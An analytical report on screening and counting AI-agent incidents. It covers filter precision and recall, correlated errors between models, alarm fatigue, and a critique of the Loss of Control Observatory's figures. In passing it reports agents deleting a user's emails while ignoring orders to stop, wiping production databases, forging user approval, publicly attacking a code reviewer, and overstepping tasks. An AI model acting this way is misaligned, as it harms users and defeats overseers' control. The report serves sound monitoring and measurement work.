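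A screening system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, can fall sharply when threats are rare. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a model that makes probabilistic decisions, to screen 970 requests to a small language model, 720 of them harmful. In one set-up, Jev screened every request and a second check reviewed some of the answers. The system answered 40 of the harmful requests and refused 10 of the 250 harmless ones. If every refusal counts as an alert, 680 of its 690 alerts were correct, a precision of 99 per cent. With the same error rates but only 1 harmful request in every 1,000, precision would be 2.3 per cent.

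Error rates measured on one set of messages don't always carry over to another. The harmless requests used to test the system came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions written to resemble dangerous ones, so the system would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversation. But a forum where agents constantly discuss keys and attacks may resemble XSTest more than ordinary conversation does.

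### Adding a second filter

A programme can run the first filter's alerts through a second, stricter filter. If the second filter has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it keeps 673 of the 748 real threats and 157 of the 15,729 false alarms. Precision rises from 4.5 to 81 per cent, but the two filters together miss 114 threats, up from 39 with the first filter alone, and overall recall falls to 85.5 per cent.

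The cheaper filter normally goes first. It often uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One common method compares a new message with examples of known threats by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a × b, multiplied number by number and added up) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a known request for keys has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a new message has (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A message at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would flag the message that scored 0.96 and pass the one that scored 0. Another method is to train a small classifier on labelled embeddings, which lets it learn from harmless examples as well.

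*Signals and Queries* (2026) illustrates the saving on a different task, finding which of 36 company policies are relevant to a conversation. Asking a language model about each policy took 36 calls and about 69,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers charge for) at every turn. The embedding method needed one embedding call and 37 millionths of a second of processing. It was less precise than the language model at equal recall, so the paper recommends using it as a first filter and, if higher precision is needed, having a language model judge what is left.

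In the worked example, the first filter passes on 2.1 per cent of messages. If a programme used an embedding filter for this stage and a language model for the next, it would save 98 per cent of its model calls, but the 39 threats that the first filter missed would never reach the model.

### Filters that make the same mistakes

The figure of 81 per cent assumes that the filters err independently, meaning that the second filter is no more likely to flag a harmless message the first one flagged than any other harmless message. But both might flag a warning against key theft, for example. The next table shows how precision changes if the second filter repeats more of the first one's errors and recall stays the same.

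| Share of the first filter's false alarms that the second repeats | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 157 | 81% |
| 7.7% | 1,211 | 36% |
| 50% | 7,864 | 8% |

The last row shows the worst case, where the first filter has already flagged every harmless message that the second would flag.

The middle row uses a figure from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing between answers is a different task from spotting threats, so 36 per cent illustrates the size of the problem but doesn't predict any real system's precision.

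Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as errors by three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for models having the same developer or similar characteristics. Similar training data may be one reason, but neither study establishes the cause.

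Different kinds of model may also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev and a second decision model with language models as graders, and found that they tended to be wrong on the same items. Running one kind after the other brought only small gains. A majority vote can also do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

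Combining large and small models is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors). But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using one as a second filter would discard many real threats.

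A programme could instead give the second filter different evidence. If the first filter reads the text, the second might check where a link leads, how old the account is or when it posts (though timing alone is weak evidence of who is behind an account). The two filters could still make the same mistakes, so the programme should run both on a small set of human-labelled messages and count how often both get the same message wrong. This applies to any programme that screens in stages, including the Loss of Control Observatory.

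Shared misses do less damage than shared false alarms when one filter follows the other. A threat that the first filter misses is lost whether or not the second would have caught it. If the second filter would also miss all 39 threats that the first missed, the pair's recall would be 90 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent for independent filters. The opposite is true if a programme raises an alert when either filter flags a message. Independent filters would then miss about 4 of the 787 threats, but filters with fully overlapping misses would miss 39.

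### Setting the threshold

Most filters score each message, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found a similar trade-off between two set-ups. With Jev screening requests alone, the system answered 2.4 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 10.8 per cent of the harmless ones. With the review of answers added, it answered 5.6 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 4.0 per cent of the harmless ones.

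The choice between them depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed threat costs M, and a message has a probability p of being a threat. Ignoring the message has an expected cost of p × M, and raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. An alert is worth raising when the first is larger, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm costs £2 of a reviewer's time and a missed threat costs an owner £400, the programme should send a message to a reviewer when the probability that it is a threat exceeds 2 ÷ 402, or about 1 in 200. Even a message that is 99 per cent likely to be harmless meets that threshold. The rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, so that about one in 200 messages with a score of 0.005 turns out to be a threat. Similarity scores are not probabilities, so a programme has to convert them using labelled examples.

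At the same prices, a large rise in precision can save little money. The second filter in the example raises precision from 4.5 to 81 per cent. It removes 15,572 false alarms, which saves £31,144, but misses 75 more threats, which costs £30,000, so the net saving is only £1,144. If a miss cost more than about £415, the programme would do better without the second filter, provided it had enough reviewers.

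The second filter is probably worthwhile when staff are limited, because reviewing false alarms leaves less time for real threats. At two minutes each, the first filter's 16,477 alerts would occupy one person for nearly 14 working weeks of 40 hours, while the 830 that pass both filters would take 28 hours. Suppose the programme can review only 2,000 alerts. If it picks them at random from the first filter's output, it will find about 91 threats. If it uses both filters, it will find 673 and still have time to read 1,170 other messages.

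A programme with too few staff to review every message that warrants it should start with the highest-scoring ones. Its working threshold is then the score at which reviewers run out of time. It should report both that score and the score above which messages are worth reviewing, so that readers can see how many went unread for lack of staff.

Reviewers can also vary how quickly they respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal takes a lot of resources but ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. On an agent forum, moderators might wait for a second alert before suspending a suspected spammer, but they would need to act on the first alert if a post was collecting keys.

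### Alarm fatigue

These calculations assume that a reviewer gives every alert full attention, but people tend to stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research into power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. In the worked example, 95 per cent of the first filter's alerts are false.

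Tired reviewers lower the programme's recall. If they hurry through the queue and dismiss 40 per cent of the real threats in it, the programme catches 57 per cent of all threats instead of 95, even though the filter performs as well as before. Attackers can exploit this by causing false alarms. Axelsson repeats an old piece of security lore that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. On an agent forum, somebody could hide a real attack among thousands of harmless messages written to trigger the filter. Grouping near-identical messages into a single alert would make the simplest version of this tactic less effective.

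The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports a security vendor's analysis of 16.9 million of its customers' alerts, of which about 73,000 involved AI tools or agents. The vendor classed 94.1 per cent of these AI-related alerts as noise, such as a coding agent opening a network connection for legitimate work. It classed another 5.8 per cent as genuine risks, such as an agent running with its permission checks switched off, and 0.02 per cent, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. A reviewer would have to read about 5,000 AI-related alerts to find one attack, but only about 17 to find either an attack or a risk.

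The vendor also reports that AI-related alerts rose 685 per cent between February and June, to nearly eight times their earlier level. The vendor handles alerts, so it benefits if readers worry about how many there are. The article also gives the same percentage for the rise in the alerts' share of the total and the rise in their volume, and both can be right only if the total hardly changed. The alerts concern agents inside companies, so they can't be used to estimate the base rate on a public forum. But if the trend is even roughly right, a review team that could keep up in February would have been overwhelmed by June.

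A programme can measure reviewer fatigue by adding known threats to the review queue, with any working links removed, and tracking the share that reviewers catch. If that share falls as the queue grows, the programme needs fewer alerts or more reviewers.

### Auditing unflagged messages

Reviewers who read only alerts can measure precision, but they cannot tell how many threats the filter missed. To estimate that, they also have to read a random sample of unflagged messages. Planted test messages are a useful supplement, but they measure recall only for threats that somebody has already thought of.

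A high percentage of harmless messages among those a filter leaves unflagged is no substitute for an audit, because the percentage is high whenever threats are rare. In the worked example it is 99.995 per cent, but a filter that never flagged anything would still score 99.9 per cent. Axelsson noticed the same effect in his own calculation, where the figure stayed close to 100 per cent however few intrusions the detector caught.

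Audits also take longer when threats are rare. Suppose people read 1,000 unflagged messages and find no threats. If a share m of the unflagged messages were threats, the chance of drawing n harmless ones in a row would be (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when m × n is 3. The 95 per cent upper limit on m is therefore about 3 ÷ n, or 0.3 per cent for this sample. At that limit, the filter could have missed 2,312 threats among the 770,749 unflagged messages, and its recall could be as low as 24 per cent. To rule out more than 75 missed threats, people would have to read about 31,000 messages without finding a threat, which would take over 1,000 hours.

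The manual review in *When Agents Talk* was far too small for this purpose, and much of it covered posts that the model had already flagged. Even if all of the roughly 400 labels that staff checked had been "benign" and correct, the same rule would allow for about 1,400 missed threats, compared with the 3,378 posts that the model marked as malicious.

Reviewers can learn more in the same reading time by sampling some messages more heavily than others. Suppose 20,000 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and find three threats. Each sampled message represents ten, so the estimate for this group is 30 missed threats. They also read 2,000 of the remaining 750,749 and find none, but that group could still contain up to about 1,100 threats.

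The second, low-scoring group is worth checking because a new kind of attack might score very low if it is unlike anything the filter has processed. In one of the evaluations that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. The programme could learn more about its filter from a single unfamiliar threat in the low-scoring group than from several near misses.

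People should do at least part of the reading, because a model may repeat the filter's mistakes. The reference labels in *Evaluating Safety Embedding Prefiltering* came from a model, so a threat that both the model and the filter missed would count as a harmless message correctly passed. Kim and colleagues found this kind of bias when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grading model overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. An embedding filter graded by a stronger model may therefore miss more threats than its published recall suggests.

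## Whether a rise in reported incidents is a rise in incidents

The best-known figures on misbehaving AI agents come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which screens posts on X in stages and counts the incidents it finds. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The Observatory's count rose almost fivefold over the winter of 2025–26, fell by about half by June and nearly doubled in July. Agents may have misbehaved more in some months than in others, but the count also depends on how many people use agents, how readily they post about incidents and how the Observatory sorts the posts.

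### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's first five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The count includes both scheming, which is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or misaligned. An agent that openly disobeys its user is therefore included.

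| Stage | What is left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Posts on X that mention AI and a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, with an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| First filter | Posts that a cheap language model rates as describing or showing deceptive, autonomous or disobedient AI | 183,420 |
| Scoring | Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scores at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
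| Removal of duplicates | Distinct incidents | 698 |

The search requires posts to include an image or a link because the team wants transcripts of what the AI system wrote rather than descriptions of it. The first filter has instructions to keep borderline posts, but it still discards 94.6 per cent of the posts it checks.

The score from 0 to 9 measures how strong and credible the evidence is, and a separate score covers harm. A claim with no evidence gets a 2. A post gets a 4 if it documents something unusual but an innocent explanation remains plausible. It gets a 5 if the evidence is clear and an ordinary error is the less plausible explanation, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. A 9 requires unambiguous, verifiable evidence of serious behaviour.

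Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Almost three-quarters had the lowest score that counts, and a minimum of 6 would have left 182. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer by name after he rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used software library.

Screenshots are easy to fake, and the Observatory's main safeguard is the prompt it gives Opus. The prompt excludes jokes, advertising, role play about conscious machines and behaviour that users deliberately provoked. It instructs the model to mark down posts with unclear context and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The team also removes cases that the model labels as experiments. Links to shared chats are more reliable than screenshots because users cannot doctor them. The team looked into the background of some cases, and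 the matplotlib agent's owner published its instructions, which did not call for anything like the attack. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention contacting the people behind the posts only as a further step that some uses might need, so a careful forgery of a believable failure could get through.

### Removing duplicates

One event can produce many posts, so the Observatory's software first grouped posts whose Opus summaries had similar wording, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, such as Claude and deleted data, if their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups. A final review of the larger groups split some and merged others, which brought the total to 698. The paper calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

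More than half of the posts removed were about one incident, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of its user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. This incident was the subject of 112 of the 895 posts.

The final review also mistakenly counted five posts about Replit's coding agent as five incidents, although the paper's descriptions suggest far fewer. Two posts are about the deletion of the same production database, two are about the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several products' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the case that made the news in July 2025, three months before the study period. The Observatory therefore dates incidents by when people post about them, which may be long after they happened.

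A few miscounted cases hardly matter in a total of 698. The merging rule could have a larger effect because it can join separate incidents that involve the same product and action. This is more likely when many incidents fall within the same 60 days, so the rule probably merged more separate incidents in February than in October. If so, the true rise in distinct reports was steeper than the published one.

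### The agreement test on 52 posts

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two sets of scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The two experts scored 0.70 with each other. Opus scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models, so the team chose it.

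The model did not necessarily outperform the experts. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is less erratic than either expert's scores and so easier to agree with. The team also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which it reports results, so some of that model's lead may be luck.

Squaring the differences makes kappa insensitive to small errors. A model that scored every post one point too high would still get a kappa above 0.9 if the posts were spread evenly over the scale. But it would turn every 4 into a 5, so the Observatory would count all of those posts as incidents.

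The test cannot give the error rate on the whole stream either. The team chose the 52 posts to include each behaviour of interest, along with some that showed none, so genuine cases were far more common in the test than among the 183,420 posts that Opus scored for real. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 or more to 1 in 1,000 of those, about 183 of the 895 accepted posts would be false positives, and a test on 52 posts is much too small to detect an error that rare. The test also gives no estimate of how many real cases the first filter removed.

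But a constant error rate could not have produced the rise. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, and ignoring duplicates, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first 32 days would be false, and about 53 of the 319 in the last 32. Genuine incidents would still have risen from 34 to 266, almost eightfold. Errors could explain the rise only if the error rate increased. The team could check this by having people score a random sample of a few hundred accepted posts, half from the autumn and half from the spring.

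### The argument that the rise is real

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the first and last 32 days of the period. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Reports, meaning posts that passed the first filter, rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. If people had only talked more about scheming, or become more hostile to AI, incidents should have risen about as fast as these two measures. They rose much faster, so something else must have changed.

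The paper's totals also give the figures for the 88 days in between:

| | 12 Oct to 12 Nov | 13 Nov to 8 Feb | 9 Feb to 12 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per day | 974 | 1,123 | 1,670 |
| Incidents per day | 2.0 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| Incidents per 1,000 reports | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

About four-fifths of the rise in the daily rate came in the last period, so an explanation has to account more for a jump in February than for steady growth since October.

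A regression in the paper's appendix estimates growth in incidents at about 47 per cent a month. When the regression also includes the two measures of online talk, its daily growth coefficient falls from 0.013 to 0.008, equivalent to about 27 per cent a month. Statistically, online talk about AI explains a good part of the growth, but a clear upward trend remains. The tests indicate that this trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but they cannot identify its cause.

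The paper's main text is appropriately cautious about the rise in reported incidents. It gives three possible explanations (more scheming, more use of agents, and more attention to good evidence) and says that its method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

### If agent use grew fourfold

Neither of the two comparisons measures how much people used agents. The count is the product of four quantities:

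incidents counted = agent sessions × P(incident in a session) × P(user posts evidence, if there is an incident) × P(Observatory counts it, if posted)

A 4.9-fold rise in the count could come from any of the four. If agent sessions had grown fourfold between the two windows while posting habits and the Observatory's filters stayed the same, the chance of an incident in a session would have risen by a factor of 4.9 ÷ 4, or 1.2. If users had also become 1.7 times as likely to post evidence, the factor would be 4.9 ÷ (4 × 1.7), or 0.7, which means agents would have become about 30 per cent less likely to misbehave in any one session.

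| Growth in agent sessions | Change in incidents per session, if posting habits stayed the same | Change if users became 1.7 times as likely to post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 times | 2.9 times |
| Twofold | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Fourfold | 1.2 times | 0.7 times |
| Sixfold | 0.8 times | 0.5 times |

The figures in the last column are probably too low. Greater use would itself produce more posts, so dividing by both numbers counts some of the same growth twice.

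Fourfold growth is an illustration, but a plausible one. Stein reports that the number of public tools grew 36-fold over 13 months, which is equivalent to tripling every four months, roughly the time between the two windows. Tool counts are weak evidence about sessions, though. Use of OpenClaw grew far more, because its first version came out only in November and it can have had hardly any users in the first window.

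Incidents that result from growth in use are still real. If ten times as many agents delete ten times as many files, ten times as many people lose files, which should matter to an insurer or regulator. The rise in total incidents is therefore easier to believe than a rise in incidents per session. It is harder still to show that models have become more inclined to scheme, because the same model will do more damage once its owner gives it access to an inbox or a production database.

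### New products and new habits

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list new products that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in February. New products bring in inexperienced users, who may give an agent too much access and are more likely to post about its mistakes. They also make different failures possible, such as a coding agent deleting a database when a chatbot could only have given bad advice about it.

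The search may favour the later months because its terms include "clawdbot", "moltbot" and "moltbook", which were of no use for finding posts in October. General terms such as "AI" would have caught many of the same posts, so the effect may be small. The Observatory could test for this effect by removing the names of products launched during the period from the search terms and recounting.

Changes in posting habits are harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise. The comparison with total reports assumes that, without a real rise in incidents, posts containing good evidence would have grown at the same pace as the rest. But 99.5 per cent of reports fell below the cut, so the total mostly tracks weaker claims and other talk. People who saw the widely shared story of the deleted emails have learned that a screenshot of an agent ignoring instructions attracts attention. If more users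 then attach full transcripts, more posts will reach a score of 5 even if agents behave as before. This would raise incidents per 1,000 reports, the ratio that is supposed to show that the rise is real.

X also gives a skewed view of AI use. Its users include many technology professionals, so coding agents are over-represented, while hospitals, schools and government offices are probably under-represented. Companies may also forbid their staff to share transcripts. These biases change whenever a new group of users joins X or a company relaxes its rules, so they can distort the trend in reported incidents as well as lower the count.

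Changes in the classifier are less of a problem within the five months, because the paper describes a single model and prompt for all the posts, than in later comparisons. So many incidents score exactly 5, the lowest accepted score, that a slightly more lenient model could add many more. If 2,000 posts a month scored 4 (an invented number), a new version that raised one in twenty of them to 5 would add 100 accepted posts a month. The Observatory could guard against this by rescoring a fixed set of old posts whenever it changes the model.

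### The July figures and the "record"

CLTR published new figures on 28 August. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory counted 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 338 in the 30 days to 7 August. Its total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026. Sina's headline also places all 1,664 in 2026, but the article gives no starting date for the count, so the total may include the cases from late 2025.

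| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) pairs its headline with the July total, but July was not a record, since its daily rate was slightly below that of the last 32 days covered by the paper. CLTR's claim is about the 30 days to 7 August, when incidents averaged 11.3 a day, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the totals are 338 and 315, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

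The near-doubling from June to July is larger, but June was a low month. The daily rate had fallen by half since March, and it seems unlikely that people halved their use of agents in that time. Models may have improved, or users may have become bored with posting. If the winter rise is evidence that models had become more inclined to scheme, then by the same reasoning the fall is evidence that they had become less so. CLTR compares the summer increase to February's in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

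Public attention may have contributed to the July increase. News that OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face came out that month, and people who read it may have been quicker to post about their own agents. The winter comparison came with measures of online discussion, but Sina's account of the August figures includes none. Hindustan Times, writing after 18 November, still relied on the August figures, so its article does not show whether the increase lasted.

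A change in severity might be more informative than a change in the total, because a general increase in posting would raise minor and serious cases together. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the share of incidents in the more serious categories has grown, particularly for deception and misalignment, but gives no numbers. That share might also have grown because users stopped posting minor cases.

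The term "loss of control" can make the figures sound worse than they are. IST reserves it for failures that nobody can contain, but the Observatory counts any clear evidence of scheming-related behaviour. In one of its August cases, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class. Some cases were much more serious, such as the destruction of a production system that held two and a half years of students' work. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions might explain the worst losses just as well as scheming does.

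Some of the Observatory's findings don't depend on the trend. One authentic transcript of an agent forging its user's approval is enough to show that this happens outside laboratories, however many people use agents.

### Counting incidents from the news

Older incident collections rely mostly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives each incident a number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incidents from May through July, or about 1.6 a day. By 21 September the numbering had reached 1697, so at least 79 more had been added since the end of July, or about 1.5 a day. The database therefore grew at a steady pace through the summer in which the Observatory's count doubled.

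The database's pace is not good evidence that the Observatory's increase was false, because it depends partly on what journalists cover and how fast the editors work. The database also numbers incidents when they are added, not when they happen. And it includes serious cases of people misusing technology that have nothing to do with disobedient agents. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her partners.

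Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours events that are new, emotional or measurably harmful. A coding agent that lies about a test seldom makes the news, and they found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. Reports can also take days or months to enter a database. Posts on X can be available within minutes, although some arrive months late, as in the Replit case. The Observatory's sample depends on what people choose to post on X rather than what news editors choose to cover. This is useful for finding technical failures but does not make the sample representative.

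The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also draws on news articles. It has logged press coverage of the Observatory's July figures as an "AI Incident". The entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, therefore counts a statistic about more than 300 events as one more event. Its AI-generated explanation justifies the label by citing "injury to persons via cyberattacks", but the entry lists the types of harm as psychological and public-interest. The press coverage mentioned the cyberattacks as background. They came from tests that AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute ran that summer, and were not among the events the Observatory had counted on X.

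The OECD states that the monitor's information does not represent its official views, but this disclaimer does not prevent double counting. A researcher who added the monitor's total to the Observatory's would count the July incidents twice, once from X and again from the article about them. The attacks mentioned in the background could raise the total further if they had their own entries. A rise in press coverage would then look like a rise in incidents. A programme that merges databases needs to trace each entry to a dated event and leave out entries that have none.

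### Who holds the denominator

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. If reports of headaches doubled, a doctor would want to know whether twice as many people were taking the drug. For agents, the equivalent number is the number of sessions in which the agent could have misbehaved. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database, so the best denominator for deletions would be the number of sessions in which the agent had permission to delete.

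The companies that run the models hold most of this information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can count sessions on their own servers, and companies that sell coding tools can often see what permissions an agent had. No single company has the full count for OpenClaw, because its users run it on models from several providers and on models they download.

Companies may regard their usage as a trade secret, but calculating the trend requires only the growth in usage. Each company could publish an index of agent sessions, with October 2025 set at 100, without revealing the actual number. If the index stood at 400 in the last window, the 4.9-fold rise in that company's incidents would be a rise of about 1.2-fold per session. The Observatory would also need to publish its counts by product, and its scoring model already records which product each post concerns.

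An index would still not correct for changes in posting habits. The companies could remove that problem by checking a random sample of their own logs against a fixed definition of an incident, whether or not the user complained. If the share of sessions containing an incident doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a company would need to check about 235,000 sessions from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would expect to find about 24 incidents in the first sample and 47 in the second. A model could check the sessions first, with people reviewing those it flags and a sample of the rest. Comparing the results with posts on X would also show what share of incidents users report, and whether that share rose in February.

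CLTR wants companies to disclose the incidents they find, including minor cases and near misses, according to Arab48. These disclosures would reveal failures that no user posts about, but they would also raise the total as soon as companies began reporting. The Observatory should keep them in a separate series from the posts on X, and each company should state how many sessions it checked.

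## How often to look

A programme can notice changes sooner by increasing how often it collects data, reviews them or reissues its threat assessment. A script can collect posts every few minutes with little effort, while a new assessment may take several people weeks, so each task needs its own interval.

### What sets each interval

The collection interval depends on how quickly evidence disappears and how many posts arrive. If a thief deletes a post after 20 minutes, an hourly collector has a one-in-three chance of storing it, while one that runs every 15 minutes will always catch it. By 31 January Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, according to Li, or about 30 a minute. If each query returned only the 100 newest posts, a collector would have to run every three minutes to get them all. Even then it would have missed most of the 4,999 posts that two accounts published in a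 single minute that day.

The review interval depends on how soon the harm begins and how long a response takes:

longest delay = collection interval + review interval + response time

Suppose owners start losing money 12 hours after a request for keys appears, and Moltbook's staff need six hours to remove the post and warn people. If the programme collects posts every 15 minutes, someone has to check the alerts at least every 5 hours and 45 minutes. With one check a day, staff would respond in time to only about a quarter of such requests.

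When harm builds up more slowly, the cost of a review matters more. Suppose each review costs £500, a harmful campaign starts once every 50 days on average, and every day of delay costs owners £1,000. If reviews are D days apart, they cost £500 ÷ D per day. A campaign waits D ÷ 2 days on average before a reviewer finds it, so the expected loss is £1,000 × D ÷ 2 ÷ 50, or £10 × D per day. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at about seven days:

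| Days between reviews | Cost of reviews per day | Expected loss per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £500 | £10 | £510 |
| 7 | £71 | £70 | £141 |
| 30 | £17 | £300 | £317 |

The best interval changes with the square root of these costs, so if a review cost a quarter as much, it would make sense to look twice as often.

The interval between assessments depends on how fast the ecosystem changes. A quantity that doubles every T days grows over a gap of D days by

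growth = 2^(D/T)

If the number of agents with access to payments doubled every four months, it would grow about 1.7-fold in a quarter and 8-fold in a year. The public tools that Stein counted grew faster, about 2.3-fold in a quarter and 27-fold in a year.

A programme can also use the formula to find the longest acceptable gap between assessments. To limit a quantity's growth to 1.5-fold, it can wait at most T × log₂(1.5), which is 2.3 months, or about ten weeks, if the quantity doubles every four months. Writing time also adds to the age of the data. If a quarterly assessment takes a month to write, its data are four months old when the next one appears, and the quantity has doubled by then.

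The formula works only while growth is steady. In early February, Moltbook's registrations were doubling about every ten days. At that rate, the site would have had 1.4 billion accounts by mid-May, but growth nearly stopped.

### An alarm for daily counts

Between assessments, a programme needs a way to notice that incidents have become more frequent. Daily counts vary by chance, so one bad day proves little, but waiting for a monthly total wastes time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from day to day:

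S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the day's count and S is a running total that starts at zero. The programme raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold chosen in advance. The value of k depends on the normal daily average, λ0, and the higher average that the programme wants to detect, λ1:

k = (λ1 − λ0) ÷ ln(λ1/λ0)

This formula comes from the likelihood ratio. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, their daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, and a count of x is (λ1/λ0)^x × e^−(λ1−λ0) times as probable at the higher rate as at the normal one. Ratios from independent days multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm for one day is x × ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0), and dividing it by ln(λ1/λ0) gives x − k. A day's count is therefore evidence of a rise if it is above k and evidence against one if it is below k. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long quiet period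 from hiding a later rise.

Suppose a programme normally counts 2 incidents a day, about the Observatory's rate in its first month, and wants to detect a rise to 4. Then k is 2 ÷ 0.693, or 2.89, which can be rounded to 3 to keep the arithmetic simple. In this invented example, the average rises on day 7:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
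| Incidents | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds on day 10, the fourth day of the higher rate. The 4 on day 5 had no lasting effect because a quiet day followed it.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. The averages below assume Poisson counts, k = 3 and a total that starts at zero:

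| Threshold | Average time between false alarms, at 2 a day | Average time to detect a rise to 4 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 188 days | 5.2 days |
| 7 | 2.4 years | 7.2 days |
| 10 | 24 years | 10.2 days |

Raising the threshold by one adds about a day of delay and roughly doubles the time between false alarms. The extra delay is worth accepting for most purposes, though perhaps not if thieves are stealing from wallets. CUSUM also does better than a simple daily limit. A rule that raised an alarm on any day with seven or more incidents would cause a false alarm every 221 days, only slightly less often than CUSUM with a threshold of 5, but would take nine days on average to detect the rise.

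The right threshold also depends on how many counts the programme follows. If it keeps separate counts for 50 combinations of product and behaviour, a threshold of 5 will cause a false alarm in one of them about every four days, and a threshold of 10 about every six months.

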